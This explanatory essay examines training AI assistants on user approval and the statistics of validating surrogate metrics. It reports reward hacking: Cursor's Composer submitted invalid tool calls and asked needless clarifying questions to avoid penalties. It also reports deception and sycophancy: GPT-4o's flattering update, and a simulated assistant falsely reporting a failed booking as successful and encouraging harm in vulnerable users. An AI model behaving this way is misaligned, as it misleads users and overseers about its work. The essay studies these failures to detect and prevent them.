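*The Boston Globe*'s policies chose among at most six offers. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{250}$ possible answers of 50 tokens. Most are gibberish, but the rest include many ways of being helpful, evasive, flattering or wrong.

Companies train assistants partly on how users react to their answers. A user may press a thumbs-up button, complain in the next message, or keep the code the assistant wrote. These reactions arrive within seconds or hours, but it can take months to find out whether advice was sound or code was reliable.

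### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the updated model was sycophantic, flattering people and agreeing with them too readily. OpenAI's fullest explanation is *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, using several reward signals to score each answer. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT users. Its other changes included fresher data and a different way of using memory. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

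A small change in weights can have this effect. Suppose a flattering answer scores one point lower than a candid one on the primary signal and three points higher on thumbs data. If thumbs data has 20% of the total weight, the candid answer wins by 0.2 points, but at 30% the flattering answer wins by the same margin.

Before release, the update did well on offline evaluations, which test a model on fixed sets of questions, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. In small A/B tests, users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

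Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They report that engineers had made many versions of the update and tested a handful on users. One version, known internally as HH, stood out because users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH prolonged conversations and praised the user too much.

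The release finished on Friday, April 25. Users complained immediately, and by Sunday OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. That night the company changed the model's system prompt, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version.

OpenAI called its explanation of the cause an early assessment. It said each change "may have played a part" and thought user feedback had likely amplified the shift, but it published no comparison that removed the changes one at a time. Hill and Valentino-DeVries are more definite, reporting that OpenAI's teams traced the problem to giving too much weight to exchanges that users had liked.

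### A test that used the training signal

OpenAI lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback among the measures it uses in A/B tests, along with side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. So the test meant to check the update relied partly on the kind of signal used to train it.

Suppose people with a poor business plan give a thumbs-up to 70% of answers that praise it and 40% of answers that point out its flaws. Before training on thumbs data, the model praises such plans 30% of the time and points out their flaws otherwise, so its approval rate is 49%. Training raises the share of praise to 90%, and approval rises to 67%. An A/B test with new users would correctly show an 18-point gain. A larger test would measure the gain more precisely but still would not show that the advice had got worse.

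Such a test is still useful because it can catch a model that scores well on old ratings but annoys new users. Preferences and daily visits are somewhat more independent of the training signal, but flattery can raise them too. The expert testers provided the most independent evidence because they judged the answers directly.

OpenAI has not published evidence that thumbs data predicted any long-term outcome before it trained on that data, and it withdrew the update too soon to learn the effect on retention. Judging by the early figures on daily visits, retention might have risen. So the update is not a known case of a validated surrogate failing to predict retention. It is much better evidence that a model can pass tests based on user approval while getting worse in ways the developer cares about.

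Afterwards, OpenAI said it would block launches over problems such as deception or personality even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give hands-on testing more weight, and let some volunteers try updates early. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". Neither statement explains how OpenAI would measure long-term satisfaction.

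The version OpenAI restored was an update from March that its chief executive, Sam Altman, also considered too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, it stayed the default until August, when OpenAI released the less flattering GPT-5. They found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Their reporting can't establish how many of these crises the chatbot caused, but some people were using it for hours every day, which would count as success on a measure of daily visits. In October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company looks at whether people return as a sign that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to.

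### Cursor: a new model every five hours

Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its programming assistant Composer on user reactions much more frequently. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues described the process in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (March 2026). Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current model and turns their reactions into rewards. It then updates the model, runs evaluations to check that nothing has become much worse, and releases the new version. The cycle takes about five hours.

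Cursor works at this speed so that nearly all the training data come from the model it is updating. Jackson and colleagues say that older data would make training more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, this training improved all three of the measures that Cursor published:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Edits that stay in the user's code | +2.28% |
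| Dissatisfied follow-up messages | −3.13% |
| Delay before a response | −10.3% |

Cursor gives no margins of error and does not say how long the test ran or how long an edit had to stay in place to count. The first two measures are also close to the reactions Cursor trains on, so this test has some of the same weakness as OpenAI's.

Composer learned at least two ways to avoid penalties without doing better work. To read a file or run a command, it has to write a tool call in a fixed format. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid call, and Composer learned to produce invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. Suppose a success earns 1 point and a failure loses 1. On a task with a 20% chance of success, a real attempt is worth −0.6 points on average and an invalid call is worth zero. Discarding an example doesn't reward it, but penalties make real attempts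 less likely, so invalid calls become more likely. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. Jackson and colleagues don't explain how they discovered the problem.

The other problem was that Composer could avoid a penalty for a risky edit by asking the user a clarifying question, since part of the reward depended on the edits it made. This was harder to recognize because good programmers also ask questions when a request is ambiguous. But the reward never penalized asking too many, and the share of responses with edits fell sharply. Cursor noticed the drop through monitoring and changed the reward until the rate stabilized.

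### Whether live users expose a bad reward

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that training on live users gives a model more ways to exploit its reward. But they argue that exploiting it is also harder, because people trying to finish their work are less forgiving than a simulation, and that each exploit "essentially becomes a bug report".

This is plausible for failures that people notice quickly. Composer usually receives feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, so if it stopped writing code, developers would complain the same day and Cursor could correct the next version. It is much less plausible for a security flaw that attackers find six months later. At one version every five hours, Cursor could release almost 900 versions in that time, and the flawed edit would count as a success because it had stayed in the code. The complaint rate can also fall because the unhappiest users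 have given up on Cursor.

Simulated training can expose exploits too. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes training in simulated coding sessions, during which the model began to leave long passages of reasoning in code comments or to use only the terminal. Engineers were watching for such behaviour and added rewards to discourage it when necessary. In both kinds of training, monitoring helped expose exploits, a role that Jackson and colleagues credit to users.

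CursorBench, one of the evaluations that Cursor runs before each release, is a more independent check than the A/B test because its scores don't depend on how users react. It uses tasks from the company's own engineers and scores code quality as well as whether the code works, but it can't measure how well the code holds up a year later.

Cursor, like OpenAI, has not published a prior check of whether its signals predict a long-term outcome, such as whether developers keep subscribing or how often their code later needs repair. Its two failures are good evidence that a learner can find gaps in a reward, but little evidence of how long a validated surrogate would remain reliable.

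### Meta and Chai: reactions compared with retention

Meta did compare its signal with retention before training on it. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied the heart-shaped "Love" reaction in the company's chatbot. New users whose share of Love reactions on the first day was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of being active in the second week. This compares different users, so it has the free-time problem, though the researchers adjusted for how much people used the chatbot that day.

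They then trained a reward model to predict Love reactions. Across ten past versions of the chatbot, none of which Meta had optimized for Love, the model's scores correlated at 0.95 with the changes in Love reactions in live tests. So the reward model predicted the surrogate well, but the only evidence that the surrogate predicted retention was still the comparison between users.

Next, Meta trained three versions that differed in how much weight they gave to predicted Love:

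| Weight on Love | Love reactions | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% |

People often leave a heart at the end of a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The most heavily optimized version sometimes said goodbye repeatedly when a message was unclear. Both optimized versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. Scores from a separate model of helpfulness fell by 4% at the lower weight and 16% at the higher one.

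The increase in goodbyes accounts for little of the gain in Love reactions. If goodbyes remained twice as likely to receive one, the increase would raise Love reactions by only two or three percent. Han and colleagues found that the most visible change was a more cheerful tone, which some people may well have preferred.

They report no retention figures for the optimized versions. Even if the relation across users between Love reactions and retention were entirely causal, it would predict almost no gain in retention. Only about 0.1% of messages received a Love reaction, so a 28% increase adds 0.028 percentage points, which would raise the odds of retention by about 0.02%. A small harm from abrupt endings or less helpful answers could easily outweigh that gain.

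Chai Research, whose app offers chatbots that play friends or fictional characters, did measure retention. The company's paper, *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023), describes a model trained on users' reactions to predict which replies would keep them engaged. The app generated several replies to each message and showed the one with the highest score. In tests with at least 10,000 new users in each group, this made conversations up to 70% longer and raised 30-day retention by more than 30%.

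So this surrogate held up under optimization for at least a month. But selecting among a few replies is mild optimization, and conversation length is close to the outcome Chai wanted, continued use. Irvine and colleagues did not measure whether talking to the chatbots longer made people better off.

### Training on ratings in controlled studies

Researchers can use simulated users to study stronger optimization without exposing real people to it. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) trained small language models on thumbs-style ratings from simulated users. In one setting, an assistant's booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. The assistant learned to report that the booking had succeeded, because users rated it badly when it mentioned the error. When the researchers used another model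 to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the assistant stopped lying but began to talk users out of booking.

In another setting, some simulated users rewarded the assistant for encouraging self-destructive behaviour. Even when these users were only 2% of the total, the assistant learned to recognize them from clues in the conversation. It encouraged the behaviour in them and gave everyone else appropriate advice. Its scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity did not change.

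An average would also hide this harm. If the 2% each lost a full point on a five-point scale of well-being, the average would fall by 0.02 points. Williams and colleagues chose settings where they expected trouble and designed the users to reward it, so their results don't show how common such behaviour is in real products.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained two versions of a shopping assistant on ratings from a simulated customer. The customer rated one version straight after the conversation, and rated the other after seeing a simulated outcome, such as whether the television they had bought had the resolution they needed. The researchers then tested the assistants on 200 people, who each used one of them to choose products whose features they could not see.

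| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

Buying an unsuitable product counted as −1 and buying nothing as zero. A suitable product scored higher the closer its price was to that of the cheapest suitable option. An A/B test based on immediate ratings would have found the two assistants about equally good. The purchases were imaginary and people learned the outcome within minutes, so the study can't measure effects that take months. But it confirms with real people that an assistant trained on immediate approval can keep that approval while leaving users worse off.

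### Approval and benefit over longer periods

Ratings of Anthropic's assistant, Claude, suggest that people penalize some harms but not others. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used a classifier to search more than 500,000 rated interactions for conversations that could distort someone's beliefs, or in which people handed over personal judgements and decisions. Such conversations received a thumbs-up more often than average, as did those in which people appeared to have adopted false beliefs. But ratings were much lower than average when people had acted on Claude's advice and regretted it, for instance after sending a message it had written.

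This fits the distinction between harms people notice and harms they don't, but the result is partly built into the method, because the classifier often identified harmful actions by the regret people expressed. Sharma and colleagues also chose the best of up to 32 answers using a standard reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses. The share of answers that encouraged people to give up their own judgement hardly rose or fell, so training on a broader reward may be much less risky than training on approval alone.

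People's first reactions to a chatbot can differ from their reactions after weeks of use. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to warmer or colder versions of a chatbot every weekday for four weeks. In the first session, people rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the difference was only 4 points, so a company relying on first-session ratings would have overestimated the lasting advantage almost threefold.

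Yet people grew sadder about ending the conversations over the month, especially with the warmer versions, which also made people more likely to want AI companionship in future. Kirk and colleagues found no discernible benefit to psychological or social health. People might therefore keep returning to an assistant that they enjoy less and that does them no measurable good. Even long-term retention would then be a poor surrogate for benefit.

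Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, found a similar conflict with flattery. For three weeks, 1,364 Americans either discussed personal problems with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or used none. Throughout the study, people rated the sycophantic chatbot more helpful than the neutral one. But its users ended up slightly less satisfied with their real social interactions than the neutral chatbot's users (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent no less time with other people. The researchers had planned the satisfaction comparison only as an exploratory one. In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three chatbots, and 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one.

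In both studies, the researchers set the chatbot's manner themselves. The results are evidence of how warmth and flattery affect people over several weeks, but they don't establish how warm or flattering a chatbot would become if a company trained it on users' ratings.

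## Holdouts, revalidation and other safeguards

Pinterest and Facebook kept measuring for longer than an ordinary test, and so found that an early gain had turned into a loss, at least for some users. A company that trains a learner on a surrogate can plan such measurements in advance. The workshop participants agreed that validating a surrogate requires at least some long experiments. Sigerson and colleagues add that even one long experiment can show how well a surrogate forecasts, though fitting a surrogate takes many more.

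### Keeping some users on the old version

Schultzberg says that after an A/B test, Spotify commonly releases the new version to 90% of users and keeps a holdout of 10% on the old one for several weeks. That is too short to measure long-term retention, but Spotify can compare the two groups' retention at, say, six weeks.

The share of a long-run effect visible after six weeks depends on how fast the effect grows. According to the workshop participants, a ranking change on social media takes about a month to reach half of its long-run effect on daily users. If the effect approaches its final level exponentially, about 62% of it appears within six weeks and 98% within six months. Some effects are slower. In a YouTube experiment with more varied recommendations, the gain in daily viewers kept growing for more than four months. The loss in Facebook's quality-term holdout appeared only some time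 after the first month.

The holdout also has to be large. Suppose the music service has 60% retention and wants to detect a change of 0.2 percentage points, with 80% power at the 5% significance level. If $r$ is retention, $\delta$ the change to detect and $h$ the holdout's share of all users, the holdout needs

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\; r(1-r)}{(1-h)\,\delta^2}$$

people. With $h = 0.1$, that is about 523,000 people in the holdout and 5.2 million in all. An even split would need only 1.9 million in all, but it would keep 940,000 of them on the old version.

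If the new version really adds 0.2 points, the service ends up with about 1,050 fewer subscribers by keeping 523,000 people off it. If the new version subtracts 0.2 points, the service loses about 9,400 subscribers among everyone else before it finds out. Engineers also have to keep the old version running.

A holdout can cover a single change or everything a team launches. In the second design, the same people stay on the version from, say, the start of the year while the team launches one change after another. The combined effect is larger than the effect of any one change, so it is much easier to detect:

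| Effect on retention (percentage points) | People in a 10% holdout | Users in all |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 (one small change) | 8.4 million | 84 million |
| 0.2 | 523,000 | 5.2 million |
| 1.0 (twenty small changes) | 21,000 | 209,000 |

The drawback of a holdout is that the company learns only the total effect of its changes. If nineteen changes each add 0.06 points and one subtracts 0.5, the holdout shows a gain of 0.64, so nobody looks for the harmful change.

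A learner makes too many changes for each to have its own holdout, so the practical design is to keep one group of people away from the learner entirely. Eppo, which sells experimentation software, recommends this for bandits, which are learners that keep trying options and shift toward those that score best. The company trains the bandit on surrogates for cancellation, but runs it inside a long A/B test that measures cancellation itself and holds out 10% to 20% of users.

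This design can detect harm whether the learner bypassed the outcome, left the tested range or increased listening among the wrong people, as long as the harm reaches the users in the test. It misses much of the effect of artists and publishers adapting, because users in both test groups choose from the same catalogue. Facebook's comparisons after 2018 had the same weakness. The design can also miss people who join later or were inactive when the company assigned the groups. Sigerson and colleagues warn that short experiments contain too many very active users, and Pinterest's occasional users show why that matters. A company can reduce this problem by assigning some newcomers to the holdout as they arrive.

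### When the treatment keeps changing

The learner changes during a holdout, so the treated group gets a different version in month six than in month one. Sigerson and colleagues write the outcome for person $i$ at time $t$ as $Y_{i,t}(Z_1, Z_2, \ldots, Z_t)$, where $Z_1$ to $Z_t$ are the versions that person has had so far. A holdout compares whole sequences of versions. Suppose the learner chooses better songs for four months, which raises retention by 0.6 points, and then starts sending reminders, which have so far lowered it by 0.3 points. The holdout still shows a gain of 0.3 points, even though the current version is driving people away.

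The company can start a new holdout every quarter, leaving each one on the policy that was current when it began. Comparing the newest group with the current policy measures the effect of the learner's recent changes. But the company has to run several old policies at once, and each group has to be large enough to detect the effect of one quarter's changes. The workshop participants listed separating the effects of individual refinements as an open problem and thought short experiments on single refinements might help.

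*Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* addresses the related problem that a permanent change keeps affecting people after the experiment ends. It predicts the long-run effect in steps, using intermediate outcomes that carry all of earlier treatment's effect on later outcomes. This suits a fixed change that stays in place, but a learner may find a new way of affecting people next month that this month's data can't cover.

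Shared training data can also make a holdout understate harm. Suppose the holdout still uses the old recommender, which retrains every night on everyone's listening, and nine tenths of that data comes from people on the new version. If the new version plays a narrow set of hits, the old one will learn that hits do well and play them too. The two groups then hear similar music, so a harm of 0.5 points might look like 0.2.

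Keeping the data separate biases the comparison the other way, in favor of the new recommender, because the old one would have only a tenth of the data and would get worse for that reason alone. Freezing the old recommender doesn't work well either, since it would never learn about new songs. A fairer test gives each version 10% of users and trains it only on their data. But the result applies to a learner with a tenth of the usual data, and that learner may be slower to find the surrogate's weak points than the one everyone else is using.

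### Revalidating on the learner's own choices

A holdout shows whether the learner has helped retention, but it doesn't show which of the surrogate's predictions were wrong. To find that out, the company has to repeat the validation on the learner's recent actions. Old long-run experiments are a poor substitute because they are a selected sample. Teams stop tests with very large effects, and they decide which others to continue partly by judgement, using signals that the surrogate doesn't include.

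Such judgement can make a surrogate look better than it is. Suppose half of the changes that add an hour of listening raise retention by 0.6 points and the other half lower it by 0.2, for an average of +0.2. Experienced staff recognize three quarters of the bad changes and stop them early. Good changes then make up 80% of the tests that run to the end, and the average effect in those tests is +0.44. No one screens a learner's choices, so a company that applied the +0.44 figure to them would predict more than twice the true gain, even if those choices were no worse than the teams' ideas before screening.

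A round of revalidation could go as follows:

1. Copy the learner's current policy and draw a random sample of what it does, with extra draws from the choices the surrogate scores highest.
2. Sort the sample into classes by how each action might affect people, such as choosing songs, starting songs automatically or sending reminders.
3. Give one randomized group the full copy, and give each of several other groups a copy without one of the classes.
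4. When the long-term outcome arrives, compare the actual effect of each class with the effect the surrogate predicted.
5. Keep the surrogate for classes where the two agree, refit it where only the size is wrong, and retire it where the direction is wrong.

The copies have to stay fixed during the measurement, because a learner that could no longer send reminders would put its effort into something else. With equal groups, each needs about 940,000 users to detect a difference of 0.2 points, so three classes and the full copy need 3.8 million. Here are invented results, each actual effect with a margin of error of about 0.14:

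| Class | Predicted effect on retention | Actual effect |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing songs | +0.60 | +0.55 |
| Starting songs automatically | +0.30 | +0.10 |
| Sending reminders | +0.50 | −0.20 |

The breakdown shows that the surrogate works for song choice, overstates the effect of automatic play, and has the wrong sign for reminders. With only an overall holdout, the company would see a gain of 0.45 points if the effects are additive, and might conclude that the surrogate merely overstated the gain.

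How often to revalidate depends on how long the outcome takes to measure and how quickly the learner changes. Suppose retention takes six months to measure and the company starts a round every three months. If the learner begins sending reminders just after a round starts, the next round begins three months later and its results arrive six months after that. By then the company has been sending reminders for nine months. Monthly rounds would cut this to seven months, but no schedule can bring it below six. If the learner releases a new policy every day, the results also come from a policy about 180 versions old. The company can use an earlier outcome, such as six-week retention, or stop the learner from adding new classes of action between rounds.

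Matching a new test to similar past experiments also helps when a company already has many long experiments. In *Many Hands Make Light Work*, Hartog, Lei and colleagues (2026) used 196 experiments at DoorDash, a delivery company. To predict a new test's effect on day 55, their method finds past experiments whose daily effects followed a similar path over the first 20 days, and fits a regression to those alone. They report that it predicts better than surrogate indices built on the same aggregated data. But if better music and a bigger like button raise likes along the same path for 20 days, the method will match them to the same past experiments, even if their later effects differ. Hartog and colleagues suggest also matching on details such as region or target population, and a company could add the class of intervention.

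A company can start checking before everyone's outcome has arrived. When users enter a test over several weeks, the earliest reach their six-month mark first. Chen (2026), in *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?*, studied a method called prediction-powered inference, which uses these early results to correct the surrogate:

$$\hat\tau = \hat\tau_Y^{\text{early}} + \lambda\left(\hat\tau_{\hat Y}^{\text{all}} - \hat\tau_{\hat Y}^{\text{early}}\right).$$

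Here $\hat\tau_Y$ is the effect on actual retention, $\hat\tau_{\hat Y}$ is the effect on predicted retention, and $\lambda$ sets how much the predictions count. Suppose retention rose by 0.20 points among the early users. The surrogate predicted a rise of 0.55 points for them and predicts 0.50 points for everyone. With $\lambda = 1$, the corrected estimate is 0.20 + 0.50 − 0.55 = 0.15 points.

This estimate doesn't need the surrogacy assumption, but it needs the early users to resemble a random sample of everyone in the test. A learner can break that condition if it changes its policy while people are still joining, because early users will have been exposed to an earlier policy than later users. In Chen's simulations, the method failed when the treatment effect drifted during enrolment.

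A large gap between the corrected and uncorrected estimates suggests a problem with the surrogate, but a small gap is only weak evidence that the surrogate is sound. In an email-marketing experiment with 64,000 customers, the surrogate index was off by 25%, and its 95% intervals contained the benchmark effect only 7% of the time. Chen's test for disagreement detected the problem in just 11% of random splits of the data, though it did detect the problem in an advertising dataset of 14 million users. In the simulations, larger samples allowed the test to detect smaller violations, but they also narrowed the index's intervals, so even smaller violations were enough to make those intervals unreliable. Chen therefore recommends treating the test as a warning, but never as proof that the surrogate is valid.

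Revalidation should also look at groups of users separately. *PROXIMA* (Amudala, 2026) proposes a score that falls when the surrogate moves the wrong way in some groups. In 80 simulated A/B tests built from public data, decisions based on early engagement agreed with the long-term outcome 98% of the time, but launching everything would have done as well because the long-term outcome favoured launching in 79 of the tests. The score also compares the surrogate in each group with the long-term effect on everyone. At Pinterest, where the overall metrics had improved, that comparison could have missed the loss among occasional users. A company should compare each group's surrogate with that group's own retention.

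### How far recent statistical methods reach

Several methods from 2023 to 2026 tolerate some error in the surrogate, or some difference between the next experiment and past ones, but a learner can still exceed the amount they tolerate.

Where a test does measure the long-term metric, but only imprecisely, Chou combines that estimate with the effect on the surrogate in one number,

$$\hat Z = a\hat P + (1-a)\hat Y,$$

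where $\hat P$ is the effect on the surrogate and $\hat Y$ the effect on the long-term metric. The weight $a$ falls as the experiment grows, because a larger experiment measures $\hat Y$ better. Chou estimated the weights from 15 Netflix tests with 50 arms, using clicks as the surrogate for plays. Clicks got all the weight below about two million users per arm, 52% at five million and about 10% at 25 million.

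Without blending, a larger experiment can make false positives more common. Suppose a change affects clicks but not plays. A larger test is more likely to detect the effect on clicks, and under Chou's assumptions, a company that judged changes by clicks alone would launch half of such changes if its tests were large enough.

The weights come from past tests, which Chou treats as independent draws from one normal distribution. The like-button example shows what can happen when a new test doesn't fit that distribution. The learner's choice raised the surrogate by 2.24 and lowered retention by 0.45. The blended effect is +0.95 if the surrogate gets 52% of the weight, so the company launches, but −0.18 if it gets 10%, so the company doesn't. Blending therefore helps when a test is large enough to measure retention well, because the surrogate then gets less weight. Chou also shows that a company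 with a better surrogate should run more and smaller tests. If the surrogate's good record is out of date, following that advice shifts weight away from retention, the measure that would reveal the problem.

Meta's approach improves how the surrogate is fitted. Sigerson and colleagues report that Meta uses past experiments as instruments to build a model of long-term effects, citing a 2026 case study by Day and colleagues. An instrument changes the surrogate and is connected with the outcome only through that change. In the standard version, the company predicts each person's listening from their test group alone, then relates retention to that prediction. This avoids the free-time problem.

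In *Long-Term Causal Inference with Imperfect Surrogates using Many Weak Experiments*, Bibaut, Kallus and colleagues (2023) split the users of each experiment to remove the noise that the surrogate and retention share. They allow some of the effect on retention to bypass the surrogate if other short-term measures track that part. They also assume, roughly, that a given change in the surrogate has the same effect on retention for all kinds of users.

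A learner that mostly adds listening for people close to burnout violates that last condition. Prompting is a problem for a different reason. The company could include a measure of it, such as the share of likes that follow a prompt, but only if past tests had varied prompting enough.

In *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox*, Hsiao, Tian and Parast (2025) consider that the relation between a surrogate and an outcome may have changed since it was measured. They have one medical study with both the surrogate and the outcome, and a new one with only the surrogate. They generate hundreds of curves that deviate from the old relation by a controlled amount, and use each curve to calculate the treatment's effect on the outcome in the new study. The resilience probability is the share of these effects that are negative, so despite its name, a higher value means the surrogate paradox is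 more plausible. The resilience bound is a low percentile of the effects, and the resilience set contains all the amounts of deviation for which that bound is at least zero.

Suppose the old relation predicts a gain of 0.5 points, and deviations from it leave the results normally distributed around that prediction with a standard deviation of 0.3. The resilience probability is then 5%, and the bound at the tenth percentile is +0.12. With a standard deviation of 0.6, the probability rises to 20% and the bound falls to −0.27. The bound stays positive up to a standard deviation of 0.39. An ordinary sensitivity analysis of the surrogacy assumption is simpler, since it calculates only the direct harm that would cancel the predicted gain, here 0.5 points.

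In both cases, someone has to judge how much deviation is plausible. In the like-button example, past tests scattered around the fitted line with a standard deviation of 0.29. An analyst who applied that figure to the learner's choice, which had a predicted gain of 2.11, would put the chance of harm below one in a trillion, yet retention fell. The method also centres its deviations on the old relation, so they are as likely to help as to hurt, but a learner selects choices that the surrogate overrates, which pushes the error in one direction. The resilience set is still useful because the company can see how wrong the surrogate would have to be without guessing how wrong it is.

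A trial also can't show whether the people whose surrogate improved are the people who benefited, because it never observes the same person both with and without treatment. In *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) consider a range of possible ways to pair results with treatment and results without it, and choose the version of the surrogate that predicts individual effects best in the worst case.

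Suppose they scale the surrogate by a factor $\beta$. Its usefulness is

$$R = 2\beta\,E[\Delta_S\Delta_Y] - \beta^2 E[\Delta_S^2],$$

where $\Delta_S$ and $\Delta_Y$ are one person's effects on the surrogate and the outcome. Let $E[\Delta_S^2]$ be 1. If the possible values of $E[\Delta_S\Delta_Y]$ run from 0.2 to 0.6, the safest choice is $\beta = 0.2$, with a guaranteed usefulness of 0.04. If they run from −0.1 to 0.6, no positive or negative $\beta$ is useful in every case, and the method sets $\beta$ to zero, which means ignoring the surrogate.

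The method can also allow for a different mix of people, such as a service's new subscribers being younger than its old ones, as long as people with the same characteristics respond as they did in the original trial. But it doesn't cover new treatments, and a learner produces a new treatment when it finds a new way to raise the score. Liu and colleagues also note that their guarantee about individual effects does not by itself rule out the ordinary surrogate paradox, which concerns average effects.

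### Limiting what the learner can do

If statistics can't cover every choice the learner might make, the company can restrict those choices, for example by keeping the learner near tested behaviour. If the learner makes no kind of change more than $c$ times as often as past teams did, the coverage coefficient is at most $c$, and the learner's average error is at most $\sqrt c$ times the past root-mean-square error. With $c = 4$, the limit is twice the past root-mean-square error. Limiting KL divergence alone gives no such guarantee, because a learner can exploit rare, badly overrated changes with almost no divergence.

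In the like-button example, suppose the company limits prompting to 0.4, two standard deviations above its past average. The learner then puts most of its effort into better music, with $v = 0.98$, and retention rises by 0.78 points instead of falling by 0.45. But this only works if the company knows that prompting is what it should limit. A general limit on every kind of change avoids that problem but also holds back good ideas. With $c = 4$, a change that made up 1% of past tests can never exceed 4% of what the learner does. And if artists adapt to the new rule, the surrogate's error in past tests is no longer a guide to its error now, even for familiar changes.

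Stopping early is easier, because the company needs only to save the policy at several stages of training and compare the saved versions on retention. Comparing four stages with the old version would take about 4.7 million users, at 940,000 per group. The evidence for stopping early comes from experiments with gold models, in which the true score rose before it fell. But there isn't always a good place to stop. In the like-button example, the learner increases prompting four times as fast as it improves the music, so retention falls from the first step. Stopping early would limit the loss but still leave retention lower than under the old version.

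Schultzberg recommends using several surrogates. He argues that if they differ enough and all correlate with the long-term outcome, a team is unlikely to over-optimize one without harming the others, but he gives no data to support this. He also suggests tracking each part of any combined score separately and being suspicious when only one improves.

How the company combines the surrogates affects which tricks a learner will use. Suppose a trick raises one surrogate by 6 and lowers two others by 0.5 each. The average rises by about 1.7, so a learner trained on the average will use the trick. If the score is the lowest of the three changes, the trick scores −0.5 and the learner avoids it. Using the lowest change doesn't help when a trick raises every surrogate, as starting songs automatically would if the surrogates were listening time, songs played and session length. OpenAI's April update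 combined several reward signals and still became sycophantic, which is another reason not to rely on numbers alone.

The company can also keep one measure out of training and use it only for checking, ideally one that the learner's likely exploits would not raise. The music service might survey people a month later about whether they still want the songs they liked. OpenAI's expert testers did this kind of checking before the April update, and Cursor's monitoring caught the fall in edits in a similar way. These cases show that an outside measure can catch a problem, but nobody has published a trial of how often it does.

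A measure like the monthly survey loses its value if the company keeps using it to choose among versions. If 100 versions have the same true average on the survey, the one that scores best will still appear about 2.5 standard errors better than average by luck. If the company then trains the next learner from the winner and repeats this, it will start to select for whatever raises survey answers, including things unrelated to whether users like the music. It can delay this by using the survey only to reject versions, and by measuring each accepted version again on new users.
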